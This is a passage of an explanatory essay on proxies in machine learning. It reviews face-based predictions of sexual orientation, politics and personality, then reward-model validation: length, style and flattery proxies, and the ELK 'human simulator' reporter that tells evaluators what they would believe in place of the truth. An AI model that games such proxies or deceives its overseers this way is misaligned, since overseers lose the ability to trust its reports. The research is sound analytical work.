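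Their main evidence came from a second model that received only the positions of facial landmarks, such as points along the jaw and the corners of the eyes. With five photographs per person, its AUC was 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The outline of the face alone gave 0.75 and 0.63. People can't change the shape of their jaw as easily as they can shave or put on make-up.

Wang and Kosinski were firmer about this conclusion in some documents than in others. According to The Conversation, they wrote in an early version of the paper that the results "provide strong support" for the theory. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) reports that they also wrote that their findings advance understanding of the origins of sexual orientation. In their later reply, Kosinski and Wang state that the study "is not about sexual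 orientation or its origins". They now argue instead that the theory makes the classifier more believable, because it predicts the differences that the classifier found.

That argument does little to support either explanation, because both predict much the same thing. Under the rival explanation, gay people's grooming and poses are on average less typical of their sex, so their photographs would also look gender-atypical. Kosinski and Wang themselves report that the lesbians in their sample wore less eye make-up, smiled less and wore baseball caps more often than the straight women.

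Nobody has derived an upper limit on how accurately facial structure can predict sexual orientation, so an AUC of 0.81 can't be ruled out as an AUC of 0.955 could be for predicting autism from a hundred common genetic variants. The argument that a model is using proxies has to be based on which other cues the photographs contain and what happens when researchers control them.

### Eyeshadow, glasses and camera angle

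Soon after the study appeared, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, with the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and the psychologist Alex Todorov, added questions about appearance to a survey of Americans. About 8,000 people reported their sexual orientation and whether they wore glasses, make-up or a beard, but sent no photographs.

*Who Are We Now*, a book by Agüera y Arcas that includes this work, gives a rule for guessing which of two women is a lesbian: if only one wears eyeshadow, guess the other, and otherwise flip a coin. The rule is right 63% of the time. By the formula used earlier for beer and refried beans, this means the two groups differ by 26 percentage points in how many wear eyeshadow. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, about things such as hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raises the accuracy to 70%. Wang and Kosinski's network was right 71% of the time for women when given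 one photograph of each.

Wang and Kosinski suggested that gay men's fainter beards might reflect less exposure to male hormones. But in the survey, gay men aged about 30 or 55 had stubble more often than straight men their age, while younger gay men mostly had it less often. Fashion can easily produce a pattern that goes up and down with age, but it's hard to see how hormones before birth would. Wang and Kosinski also linked straight men's darker skin to hormones, but it could have come from the sun, since straight men in the survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors.

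Agüera y Arcas proposes that camera angle could explain the differences in face shape. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, while one taken from above makes the jaw look smaller and the eyes bigger. In a 2017 study of pictures on the dating app Tinder, heterosexual men were more than twice as likely as heterosexual women to shoot from below, and the women were about 50% more likely than the men to shoot from above. If people looking for a partner of their own sex tend to hold the camera at eye level, gay men's jaws will look narrower than straight men's, and lesbians' jaws wider than straight women's, even if the faces are identical.

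The survey shows that proxies are available, but not that the network used them. The comparison also covers only women, while the network did much better on men.

Studies of human judges provide more direct evidence, because some changed how the photographs were obtained. In one early experiment with Facebook pictures, people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 52% when the researchers used pictures that the men's friends had posted. Agüera y Arcas cites several other studies in which judges did no better than chance once pose, lighting, glasses and make-up were controlled. But Gelman and colleagues describe an experiment by Tabak and Zayas in which 24 students judged 400 faces without glasses or jewellery and were right 60% of the time, although the faces could still differ in expression.

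### Wang and Kosinski's defence

Kosinski and Wang acknowledge that gay and straight people differ in grooming, but give several reasons to think that the model detects more than that. One is that VGGFace is designed to recognize a person across photographs, so it should rely on features that stay the same. This probably reduces the influence of lighting and background. The argument is weaker for glasses, beards and habitual make-up, because many people wear them in every picture, which makes them useful for recognition.

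They also point to heatmaps that highlight the face and not the background. But eyeshadow, stubble and smiles are all on the face, so these heatmaps can't separate facial structure from grooming or expression.

Kosinski and Wang also infer that dating photographs aren't especially revealing, "at least, not to humans", because human judges did no better on them than judges in earlier studies had done on standardized photographs. But elsewhere in the document they argue that people are poor at noticing cues that an algorithm can use. If so, the judges' scores are weak evidence of which cues were available to the algorithm.

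The pair also tested their classifier on Facebook pictures, a useful check against a quirk of one website, and describe the accuracy as comparable. Gelman and colleagues describe the classifier as working less well there. They also note that the researchers chose the roughly 900 men in that sample because the men said they were looking for a male partner and had liked at least two pages such as "Gay and Fabulous". These men were open about their orientation and may have been signalling it in their pictures too, so testing on a second website doesn't rule out a proxy that appears in people's pictures on both.

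Gelman and colleagues object mainly on that last point. "Gaydar" originally meant the ability of gay people to recognize one another through signals that outsiders might miss, so they suspect that many of the distinguishing features are deliberate choices. They don't reject Wang and Kosinski's empirical results, but they criticize the study for treating the face as free of social information and then attributing what remains to biology.

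### A replication with 25 patches of colour

John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment with new data. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) used 20,910 photographs from dating websites, of people aged 18 to 35 from many countries. Leuner rebuilt the two earlier models and trained a third on pictures shrunk to five by five pixels, in which the eyes, nose and jaw are no longer recognizable.

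| Input (one photograph per person) | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole face, through VGGFace | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Landmark positions only | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Five-by-five grid of colours | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The grid of colours predicted as well as the landmarks and nearly as well as the whole face. It contains rough information about hair, beards, skin tone, brightness and the background. So a model can come close to the full result without detailed information about facial structure, though the full network may have used something else.

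The replication confirms that dating photographs predict the label, but its detailed results differ from the original's. Wang and Kosinski's models did better on men, while Leuner's did better on women. The outline of the face was among the best predictors in the original study but among the worst in the replication, where the eyes were the best. If prenatal hormones left the same mark on everyone's face, one would expect the two studies to agree more closely on where it is. But the samples differed in age, race and country, and Leuner thinks that some transgender women among the straight women may have made the female groups easier to separate.

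Leuner also tested some of the proposed proxies. Balancing the men so that half of each group had facial hair lowered the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.67, and balancing glasses had the same effect. Neither cue can explain much of the result for men, although beard style could still be informative even when equal shares of each group have beards. Too few straight women wore glasses to repeat the glasses test on women.

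The evidence on camera angle is less clear than Leuner's summary that head pose isn't correlated with sexual orientation. Leuner found a correlation of 0.16 between orientation and the sideways tilt of the head among men, and one of 0.10 between orientation and the vertical angle among women. Correlations this small still matter because the model's own performance is modest. If tilt is normally distributed, a correlation of 0.16 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59, which is half as far above chance as the model's AUC for men. Leuner had also discarded every picture with a vertical angle above 10 degrees, which removed some of the variation that the critics had in mind. And software estimated the angles from the faces, so it may have mistaken a small jaw for a high camera.

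In another test, three people photographed themselves twice, changing their glasses, facial hair or make-up and the angle of the camera. All three models gave both pictures of each person the same label. Leuner calculates that this would happen by chance only once in 512 times, but that assumes the models were independent, and they weren't, because they had learned from the same photographs. A test of three people is also far too small to support the claim that the models are unaffected by presentation. Matching labels don't show that the scores stayed the same either, since a score can change a lot without crossing the cut-off.

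A more serious problem is that Leuner's pictures of gay and straight people came largely from different websites. The first website had too few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for gay women. All the pictures of straight people came from the first site, while the other two supplied about 90% of the downloaded pictures of gay men and 93% of those of gay women. If the final selection had the same proportions, a model that only recognized the website could reach an AUC of about 0.95. The actual scores were much lower, so the models can't have recognized the websites reliably, but even slight differences in image processing or in the users' nationality could have contributed to the scores. The colour grid would be particularly sensitive to such differences.

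Leuner describes dividing the photographs at random into twenty parts for training and testing, and doesn't mention keeping each person's pictures together. If one person's pictures were split between training and test sets, VGGFace, which was built to recognize individual faces, could match them. This would inflate the scores most for people with several photographs. With three pictures per person, the AUCs rose to 0.78 and 0.88.

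The author note lists a second replication, Dawei Wang's 2022 paper *Presentation in self-posted facial images can expose sexual orientation*. Its title attributes the signal to how people present themselves.

### Doubts about the original data

Wang and Kosinski shared an anonymized version of their data, and a blog post, *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (Gelman, 2024), passed on an analysis of it by anonymous researchers. Wang and Kosinski's paper describes trimming the collection at random to balance the groups. The critics shuffled the data five million times and applied this procedure each time. It always left between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, but the paper reports 3,947. The gap was larger for women, with between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians left, compared with the 3,441 reported. The critics also shuffled a later version of the data once and retrained the model, and every AUC was below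 0.57.

If that is right, the published figures don't follow from the published data. Gelman thought the dataset probably hadn't been assembled quite as described, but he hadn't examined the data or run the code, and he doubted that the critics had excluded every innocent explanation. The researchers removed some variables from the shared files and added a little noise to protect the participants, which should change the results only slightly. But a programming mistake that separated the faces from their labels during the shuffle would also produce an AUC close to chance.

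Until someone openly checks the analysis, the 0.81 and 0.71 figures deserve less confidence than they usually receive. The broader finding that dating photographs predict the label also has support from the replications.

### Politics, with the make-up removed

Kosinski next applied face recognition to politics, in work with the best controls in the field. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021) used Facebook and dating-website pictures of more than a million people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given the faces of one liberal and one conservative, the model correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges.

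Some of the accuracy came from demographics, because older people, men and white people are more often conservative in these countries. When both people in a pair had the same age, sex and ethnicity, accuracy fell to 69%. Kosinski also measured head angle, facial expression, facial hair and glasses, which together predicted politics with 59% accuracy. The 10-point gap between 59% and 69% doesn't necessarily come from facial structure, because the measurements were coarse and a network can detect the cut of a beard, the quality of the camera and whether someone has a tan.

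Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) therefore took their own photographs for *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images of expressionless faces even when controlling for demographics and self-presentation*. They brought 591 people into a laboratory, removed make-up and jewellery, pulled everyone's hair back, and photographed their neutral faces from the front under the same conditions. The label was each person's score on a political questionnaire.

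The model's predictions correlated with that score at 0.31 when age, sex and ethnicity could contribute, and at 0.22 after the researchers removed their influence. With 591 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.22 runs from about 0.14 to 0.30, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. The questionnaire's internal consistency was 0.94, so unreliable labels can't have lowered the correlation by much.

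If the scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.22 means that the model, given one person from the more conservative half of the sample and one from the more liberal half, would correctly pick the more conservative one about 60% of the time. The earlier study's figure with demographic controls was 69%, so roughly half of the advantage over chance remains in the laboratory. The comparison is rough, because a model trained on a few hundred faces will learn less than one trained on a million, which may explain some of the loss.

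Human raters did as well as the algorithm on the laboratory photographs, with a correlation of 0.21, so people can perceive the remaining signal too. The model trained on the laboratory photographs also predicted the politics of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians from ordinary photographs, with a correlation of about 0.13. This is good evidence that the model learned something about faces, because it can't learn to rely on haircuts or camera angles from pictures in which these don't vary. But the prediction is very weak, accounting for less than 2% of the variation.

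Conservatives in the study tended to have larger lower faces. This could reflect bone structure, but body weight also changes the lower face, and weight varies with income, region and habits that are linked to politics. Weight is a confounding proxy if the claim is that people are born with politically distinctive faces, but it is part of the intended signal if the claim is that a neutral face carries information about politics.

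### Personality and MBA graduates

Research on personality has weaker controls. For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues collected 31,367 photographs from 12,447 volunteers, who also filled in a questionnaire on the "Big Five". These are the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

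The average correlation between the networks' predictions and the questionnaire scores was 0.24. At that level, the predictions correctly identify the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people about 58% of the time. These correlations are far below any limit set by the questionnaire's reliability, so the argument from excess accuracy does not apply to them.

Conscientiousness was the easiest trait to predict, with correlations of 0.36 for men and 0.34 for women. The volunteers supplied their own photographs, and a conscientious person may well take more trouble to find good light, face the camera and tidy up first. A model could then predict the trait from the care that went into the picture. This is a conjecture, and the study has no laboratory photographs to test it against. Kachur and colleagues left the relative contributions of facial structure and other features of the pictures to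 future research, so nobody knows how much of the 0.24 comes from facial structure.

They nevertheless suggested a cause. Andrews and colleagues quote them as calling the results evidence of "a potential biological basis" for the association, on the grounds that genes influence both faces and personality.

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue (2025) applied the method to the labour market. An algorithm assigned Big Five scores to 96,000 MBA graduates, using photographs mostly from LinkedIn. The scores predicted the rank of the graduates' business schools, their pay, their seniority and how their careers progressed. They correlated only modestly with grades and test results, and added about as much as those did to predictions of success at work.

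The controls for grades and test scores show that the photographs aren't just a stand-in for academic ability, but not that the algorithm measured personality. Employers also see faces, and may treat people differently because of them. Agüera y Arcas describes experiments in which participants judged a chief executive's decision to be fairer if the executive had a trustworthy-looking face, and invested more money with trustworthy-looking partners even when they knew the partners' record. If recruiters react the same way, a score that captured only first impressions would predict pay. A score that detected who could afford a professional photographer would also predict pay.

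A direct check would compare the photograph scores with personality questionnaires from the same graduates and test whether the questionnaire results explain the link between the scores and pay. If the photograph scores still predicted pay among graduates with identical questionnaire results, then either the scores would reflect something in the pictures other than personality, or the questionnaires would be missing part of personality.

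### What accuracy says about the label

Andrews and colleagues place this research in the tradition of physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the face. They object that researchers repeatedly train a model, find that it predicts the label better than chance, and treat that accuracy as confirmation of a theory about why faces and the trait are connected. Accuracy shows only that some pattern in the pictures correlates with the label. Hormones, eyeshadow and camera angles could all produce the same AUC, and a higher AUC isn't evidence for one over the others.

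Their second objection is to the labels. Sexual orientation, personality and honesty aren't directly observable, so researchers have to infer them from something like a dating profile or a questionnaire. Each science has its own standards for when such an inference is sound, and Andrews and colleagues argue that machine-learning studies tend to skip them. Their worst example is a paper by Kabir and colleagues that sorts faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" with 89.5% accuracy. The researchers collected the pictures from the internet and never explain how they decided which category each person belonged in. Another study, by Tsuchiya and colleagues, reports high accuracy at detecting lies but had only four participants.

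This second objection applies much less to the stronger studies. People are a reasonable authority on whom they want to date and how they vote, and psychologists have spent decades testing Big Five questionnaires. Still, Gelman and colleagues point out that identity, desire and behaviour don't always coincide, and that a two-way division leaves out everyone in between. Wang and Kosinski's data excluded bisexual people, which probably made the task easier, just as recruiting only clear cases raises the AUC of a genetic study. Kosinski and Wang answer that any bisexual people mislabelled as gay or straight would have lowered the accuracy. Labelling errors would have that effect, but this answer doesn't address the effect of excluding bisexual people.

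Andrews and colleagues also draw on older critics who faulted physiognomy for offering no causal mechanism. The lack of a mechanism is a good reason to reject a causal explanation, but requiring one is too strict a test of whether a correlation is real. For example, networks could predict sex from retinal photographs before anyone had identified anatomical differences that might explain the result.

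The best reply to the critics is that a small association that survives strict controls is still an association. The clearest example is the laboratory study of politics, which found a correlation of 0.22 among people without make-up, jewellery or expressions. Its model also had slight success on politicians it had never seen. Anyone who claims that faces contain no information about political views has to explain both results. The other remaining explanations, such as weight or health, also involve the face.

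But this reply doesn't apply to the larger effects. A correlation of 0.22 in the laboratory doesn't validate a figure of 72% from Facebook, and a result about politics doesn't show that facial structure reveals sexual orientation. For orientation, the best evidence still comes from pictures that people chose to attract a partner. Height shows how small a real physical difference can be. In the American survey, very tall women were over-represented among lesbians, yet guessing that the taller of two women is the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

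Kosinski and Wang also make an argument that doesn't depend on facial structure. Their stated aim was to warn gay people about a threat to their privacy, and they note that the threat remains even if grooming and fashion account for the whole result, since many such choices are unconscious and hard to give up. They are right, because a government that wanted to find gay men from their profile pictures wouldn't care whether its software had learned about jaws or glasses. For the purpose of the warning, everything in the photograph is intended signal, including eyeshadow. Eyeshadow becomes a proxy when researchers cite the same AUC as evidence about fixed features or prenatal hormones.

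The laboratory method used for politics could test that second claim. Researchers would need to photograph several hundred gay and straight volunteers without make-up under identical conditions, and match the groups for age, ethnicity and weight. An AUC near 0.8 would be strong evidence for a difference in facial structure, though not for any particular cause of it. If the AUC fell to 0.55, most of the original result would have come from how people photograph themselves.

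## Validating reward models and other learned objectives

Researchers mislead their readers when they report that a model detects bone structure but it is using eyeshadow. A proxy in a reward model also affects how another model behaves. A reward model learns from human preferences to score responses, and developers use its scores to train another model, such as a chatbot. If the scores follow length instead of quality, the chatbot learns to write long answers. A trained system's learned objective is what it actually scores highly or pursues, which may differ from what its designers intended.

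### How a reward model learns from comparisons

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, scores each response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model scores two responses equally, it gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% probability, and one that scores 2 points higher has 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the other's. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

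The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt would not change it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that most pairs of responses occur only once in the training data, so a network can lower the penalty by scoring the responses while ignoring the prompt.

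Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes several responses and the user sees the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the chatbot so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The usual measure of a reward model is the share of new pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher, where chance is 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one right response against three wrong ones, which lowers chance to 25% for most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. The best model tested averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognizing on-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

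These figures are for responses that the benchmark's makers chose. During RLHF, the reward model scores what the chatbot writes at each stage of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead if those outputs are very different from the benchmark responses.

### What annotator agreement allows

The agreement rate between two annotators limits how accurately any model can predict one annotator's choice. Applying this limit requires an agreement rate and a model's accuracy for the same group of annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports both for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so by the formulas given earlier, the limit is between 72.6% and 83.6%. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of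 the choices of annotators who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of other annotators' choices, and neither figure suggests that the models exceeded the limit.

When nobody has published an agreement rate, the calculation can run backwards. A model with accuracy a is within the ceiling only if annotators agree at least a² + (1 − a)² of the time. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs of chatbot answers for which a person had picked a clear winner. The better of the two gives these figures:

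| Type of prompt | Pairs | Accuracy | Lowest agreement rate that would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 78% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 62% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 61% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 59% |

Only the mathematics result requires high agreement between annotators. If they agreed on just 72.6% of the mathematics pairs, the rate reported for InstructGPT, the accuracy ceiling would be at most 83.6% and the model would exceed it by 4 points. But with 120 pairs the standard error is 3 points, and people probably agree more about mathematics, where an answer is often plainly wrong. Using an agreement rate from another dataset can easily create a false alarm.

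Votes from public chatbot comparison sites pose another problem because the voter usually also wrote the prompt, which may reveal something about their tastes or needs. A model could legitimately use this information to predict the vote better than the agreement between two outside annotators would suggest.

If a reward model's accuracy exceeded a sound limit, the cause would be leakage or, as with the comments judged for rudeness, the model's use of individual annotators' habits. A faulty agreement rate could also make accuracy appear to exceed the limit, for instance if the people in the agreement study were less careful than those who supplied the labels.

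Benchmarks with checkable answers have much higher ceilings. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a check of 50 comparisons that leading models often got wrong, taken from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Three doctoral students in language technology judged each comparison, and their majority matched the official label in 98% of cases. Human disagreement therefore can't explain many of the models' errors on these comparisons, although 49 matches out of 50 are compatible with a label error rate of several percent.

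A few preference datasets contain several annotations for each comparison, which makes it possible to estimate irreducible error directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of these datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3, to build soft labels. Averaging the minority's share of the votes would give a single estimate in place of the wide range from the agreement formula. But with only a handful of annotators per comparison, that estimate would be too low, and a reward model whose error is below the true minimum could go undetected.

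### Length as a stand-in for quality

Accuracy below the ceiling does not show that a reward model has learned the intended target, because it may be using a proxy. Length is the best-studied example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT, where annotators compared answers to questions; Stack, where upvotes on technical answers provided the labels; and RLCD, where a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse responses.

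They then ran RLHF twice on each dataset, once with the reward model and once with a reward that depended only on the answer's length. The second reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L was a target length between 120 and 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). Twelve simulated annotators, built on commercial language models, compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
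|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between its scores and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate after RLHF with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after RLHF with length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The reward models had learned more than length, since they were 6 to 17 points more accurate than always choosing the longer response. But on WebGPT and RLCD, RLHF raised reward mostly by making outputs longer. When Singhal and colleagues compared outputs of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT and 27% on RLCD. On Stack, where the starting model's answers were already near the length limit, 53% remained.

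The simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers, which would inflate both win rates. But that bias can't fully explain the results. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Rewarding length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting kept the model from padding with repetition and pushed it towards more descriptive text.

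Length isn't always a proxy, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. To separate length from usefulness, researchers balanced the training data so that the better response was as often shorter as longer. Accuracy fell to 52.6% on WebGPT, close to guessing, but only to 61.9% on Stack and 73.1% on RLCD. Most of the WebGPT reward model's small advantage over chance apparently came from length.

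Comparing reward models by accuracy can miss a large difference in how much they rely on length. In another change to the training data, the team added pairs in which the losing response came from a different prompt. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%.

A reward model can come to rely on length even when the labels contain no information. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of a dataset before training. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and one model stayed above 61% until more than 30% of the labels were wrong. This robustness is not necessarily alarming, because a model can still learn which responses people prefer when fewer than half of the labels are randomly swapped, since the better response still wins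 more often than it loses.

The result at 50% is more troubling. Accuracy fell to chance, as it should when the labels are noise, but the scores correlated more strongly with length (0.39) than they did after training on clean labels (0.16). A developer who used such a model for RLHF would still push a chatbot towards longer answers.

### Changing the prompt or the style

A reward model that depends on the user's request should change its scores when the request changes. Mao and colleagues took pairs of responses and replaced their prompts with random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps between a published reward model's scores for the two responses stayed centred on their original values. This result is hard to interpret on its own, because a clear, accurate answer may be better than a muddled one even when both are off topic. The reward model had also trained on these datasets and might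 have memorized which response won.

Their experiment with altered training data is cleaner. They built a dataset in which the chosen response was longer 80% of the time and trained two models on it. They trained the first in the ordinary way. For the second, they postponed the pairs that the model could already separate without considering the prompt. The first model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench and the second 55.8%. Both scores are low, but the comparison suggests that a preference for length formed early and interfered with other learning.

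*Poolwise* (2026) scores the same response under four prompts: the original and three for related tasks. By chance, the original prompt would give the highest score 25% of the time. With the original response, it did so 94% to 97% of the time. When a fixed reply replaced the response, five of seven models fell to chance. For the other two, the original prompt still gave the highest score 43% and 47% of the time, so part of their success came from the prompt itself rather than from how well the response fitted it.

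These results are compatible with Mao and colleagues' finding. A reward model may match responses with prompts just by lowering its scores for every response that doesn't fit, and still rank two responses in the same order whatever the prompt is. RLHF and best-of-N sampling depend on that ranking.

Comparing scores across prompts introduces another proxy, prompt length. In one *Poolwise* analysis, all 17 reward models gave lower average scores to responses when the prompt was in the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while people's helpfulness ratings barely differed between the halves. Bradley–Terry training doesn't prevent this because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

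*RMGAP* (2026) is designed so that a reward model can't succeed by ignoring the prompt. Each prompt comes with four responses, and each response is the right one for a different version of the prompt. A model that ignores the prompt always ranks the four responses in the same order, so over a full set it picks the right response exactly one time in four, or exactly half the time when comparing two responses. A reward model that scores clearly above those levels must therefore be using the prompts.

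Testing whether a reward model relies on style requires a different design. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to write both a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, so that the writer's style couldn't reveal which was correct. Each response was produced in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

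| Comparison | Accuracy of a model that follows style alone |
|---|---|
| Correct response has the more elaborate style ("easy") | 100% |
| Both have the same style ("normal") | 50% |
| Incorrect response has the more elaborate style ("hard") | 0% |

A leading reward model scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Its average over all three conditions was 70.1%, so it must have averaged about 82% on the easy and normal ones. This suggests that the model could often detect the error, but that an elaborate style often outweighed the error in its scores.

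The paper's Schrödinger's cat example shows how little the scores of correct and wrong explanations can differ. The correct response scored 4.48, an equally short wrong one 4.47 and a longer wrong one 4.66. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer wrong answer has only a 54.5% chance of being preferred to the correct one. Best-of-N sampling picks the highest score however small the gap, so it would choose the longer wrong answer every time.

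*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has since introduced new training data and raised the best average on RM-Bench from 70.1% to 82.4%. But RM-Bench is built around length and formatting, so it can't detect whether a reward model relies on other proxies, such as flattery or jargon.

### Editing a single attribute

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to strengthen one attribute, then rewrote that version to weaken the attribute again. Comparing the two rewritten versions keeps any general effect of rewriting out of the result. For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority judgment with the choices of four reward models and three large language models acting as judges.

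Across all the attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with about half for random choices. Not all of that disagreement is error, because a majority of three votes is a noisy label and even a perfect model of human taste would sometimes disagree with it. For vagueness and jargon, though, the reward models disagreed more than half the time, and noise in the human votes can't explain a result worse than chance.

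Comparing a model's preferences with people's helps show whether the model is relying on a proxy. The models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time. The reward models' choices also resembled people's when a response agreed with the user. The language models acting as judges, however, chose the more flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

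The training data offer a partial explanation. When only one of two responses contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. These imbalances are modest, but the reward models learned strong preferences from them. In the edited pairs, the attributes had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

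Edits can change more than the intended attribute. In one of the paper's examples, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also specifies 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A reward model that scored the longer version higher might be responding to the added detail rather than the length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the edited response was the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the edited version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores stayed about the same, so a developer who watched only that benchmark would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

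### When the evaluator can't tell

All these tests assume that somebody can recognize a good response. If an answer contains an error that no annotator notices, the label records how good the answer looked. The labels then don't capture the target, and collecting more of the same kind won't fix that.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the difficulty with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond in the vault by choosing among complicated plans. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while the camera still shows a diamond. A system that correctly predicts the false video must somehow represent the tampering that causes it.

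The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. They use cases simple enough for people to label confidently. At least two reporters would fit those labels:

1. The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
2. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and gives that answer.

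If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give identical answers, so training penalises them equally. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to deceive people, and nobody can label those cases correctly. If people do make mistakes in the training cases, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes. For example, if they mislabel 50 of 1,000 videos, the direct translator matches 950 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000.

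In that example, a reporter that only tells the truth can't match more than 95% of the labels, so one that matches 99% must be using something else, such as a model of the evaluators. Developers could apply this check if they later learned the truth about the training cases, or if they planted some deceptive cases and recorded the answers themselves. But the check could miss a human simulator that imitates people imperfectly and matches only 93% of the labels.

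The argument doesn't show that training will produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural solution, and they don't claim to know which solution training would find. But they want a method that works even in the worst case they can imagine.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes one proposal, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. An honest reporter's answers depend on hidden facts, so they can differ even when the video looks the same. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video, regardless of which is true. Its answers vary just as much as the honest reporter's.

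Better-equipped annotators can narrow the gap between the label and the target. In an experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three comparable datasets. Giving them guidelines and a description of each task improved the resulting reward model by 1.1 points. Letting them also use search engines and strong language models improved it by 3.2 points. These tools can help annotators catch more errors, but a model trained on their labels still learns nothing directly about the errors they miss.

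### Probes for truth and deception

Another approach uses probes to look for a representation of truth inside the model. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes a language model's internal activity as input. Researchers run true and false statements through the model, record the activity and train the probe to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. If the model represents whether a statement is true, the probe might learn to detect that representation, and could then be used to classify statements nobody can check.

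Labels create the same difficulty as before. The statements in the training set are ones that people know to be true or false, so "true" and "what most people believe" coincide in every case. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. They completed each question with "yes" and with "no" and looked for a probe whose outputs, p₊ and p₋, behaved like probabilities of truth. The probe minimized

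(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rules out the trivial solution of answering 50% to everything.

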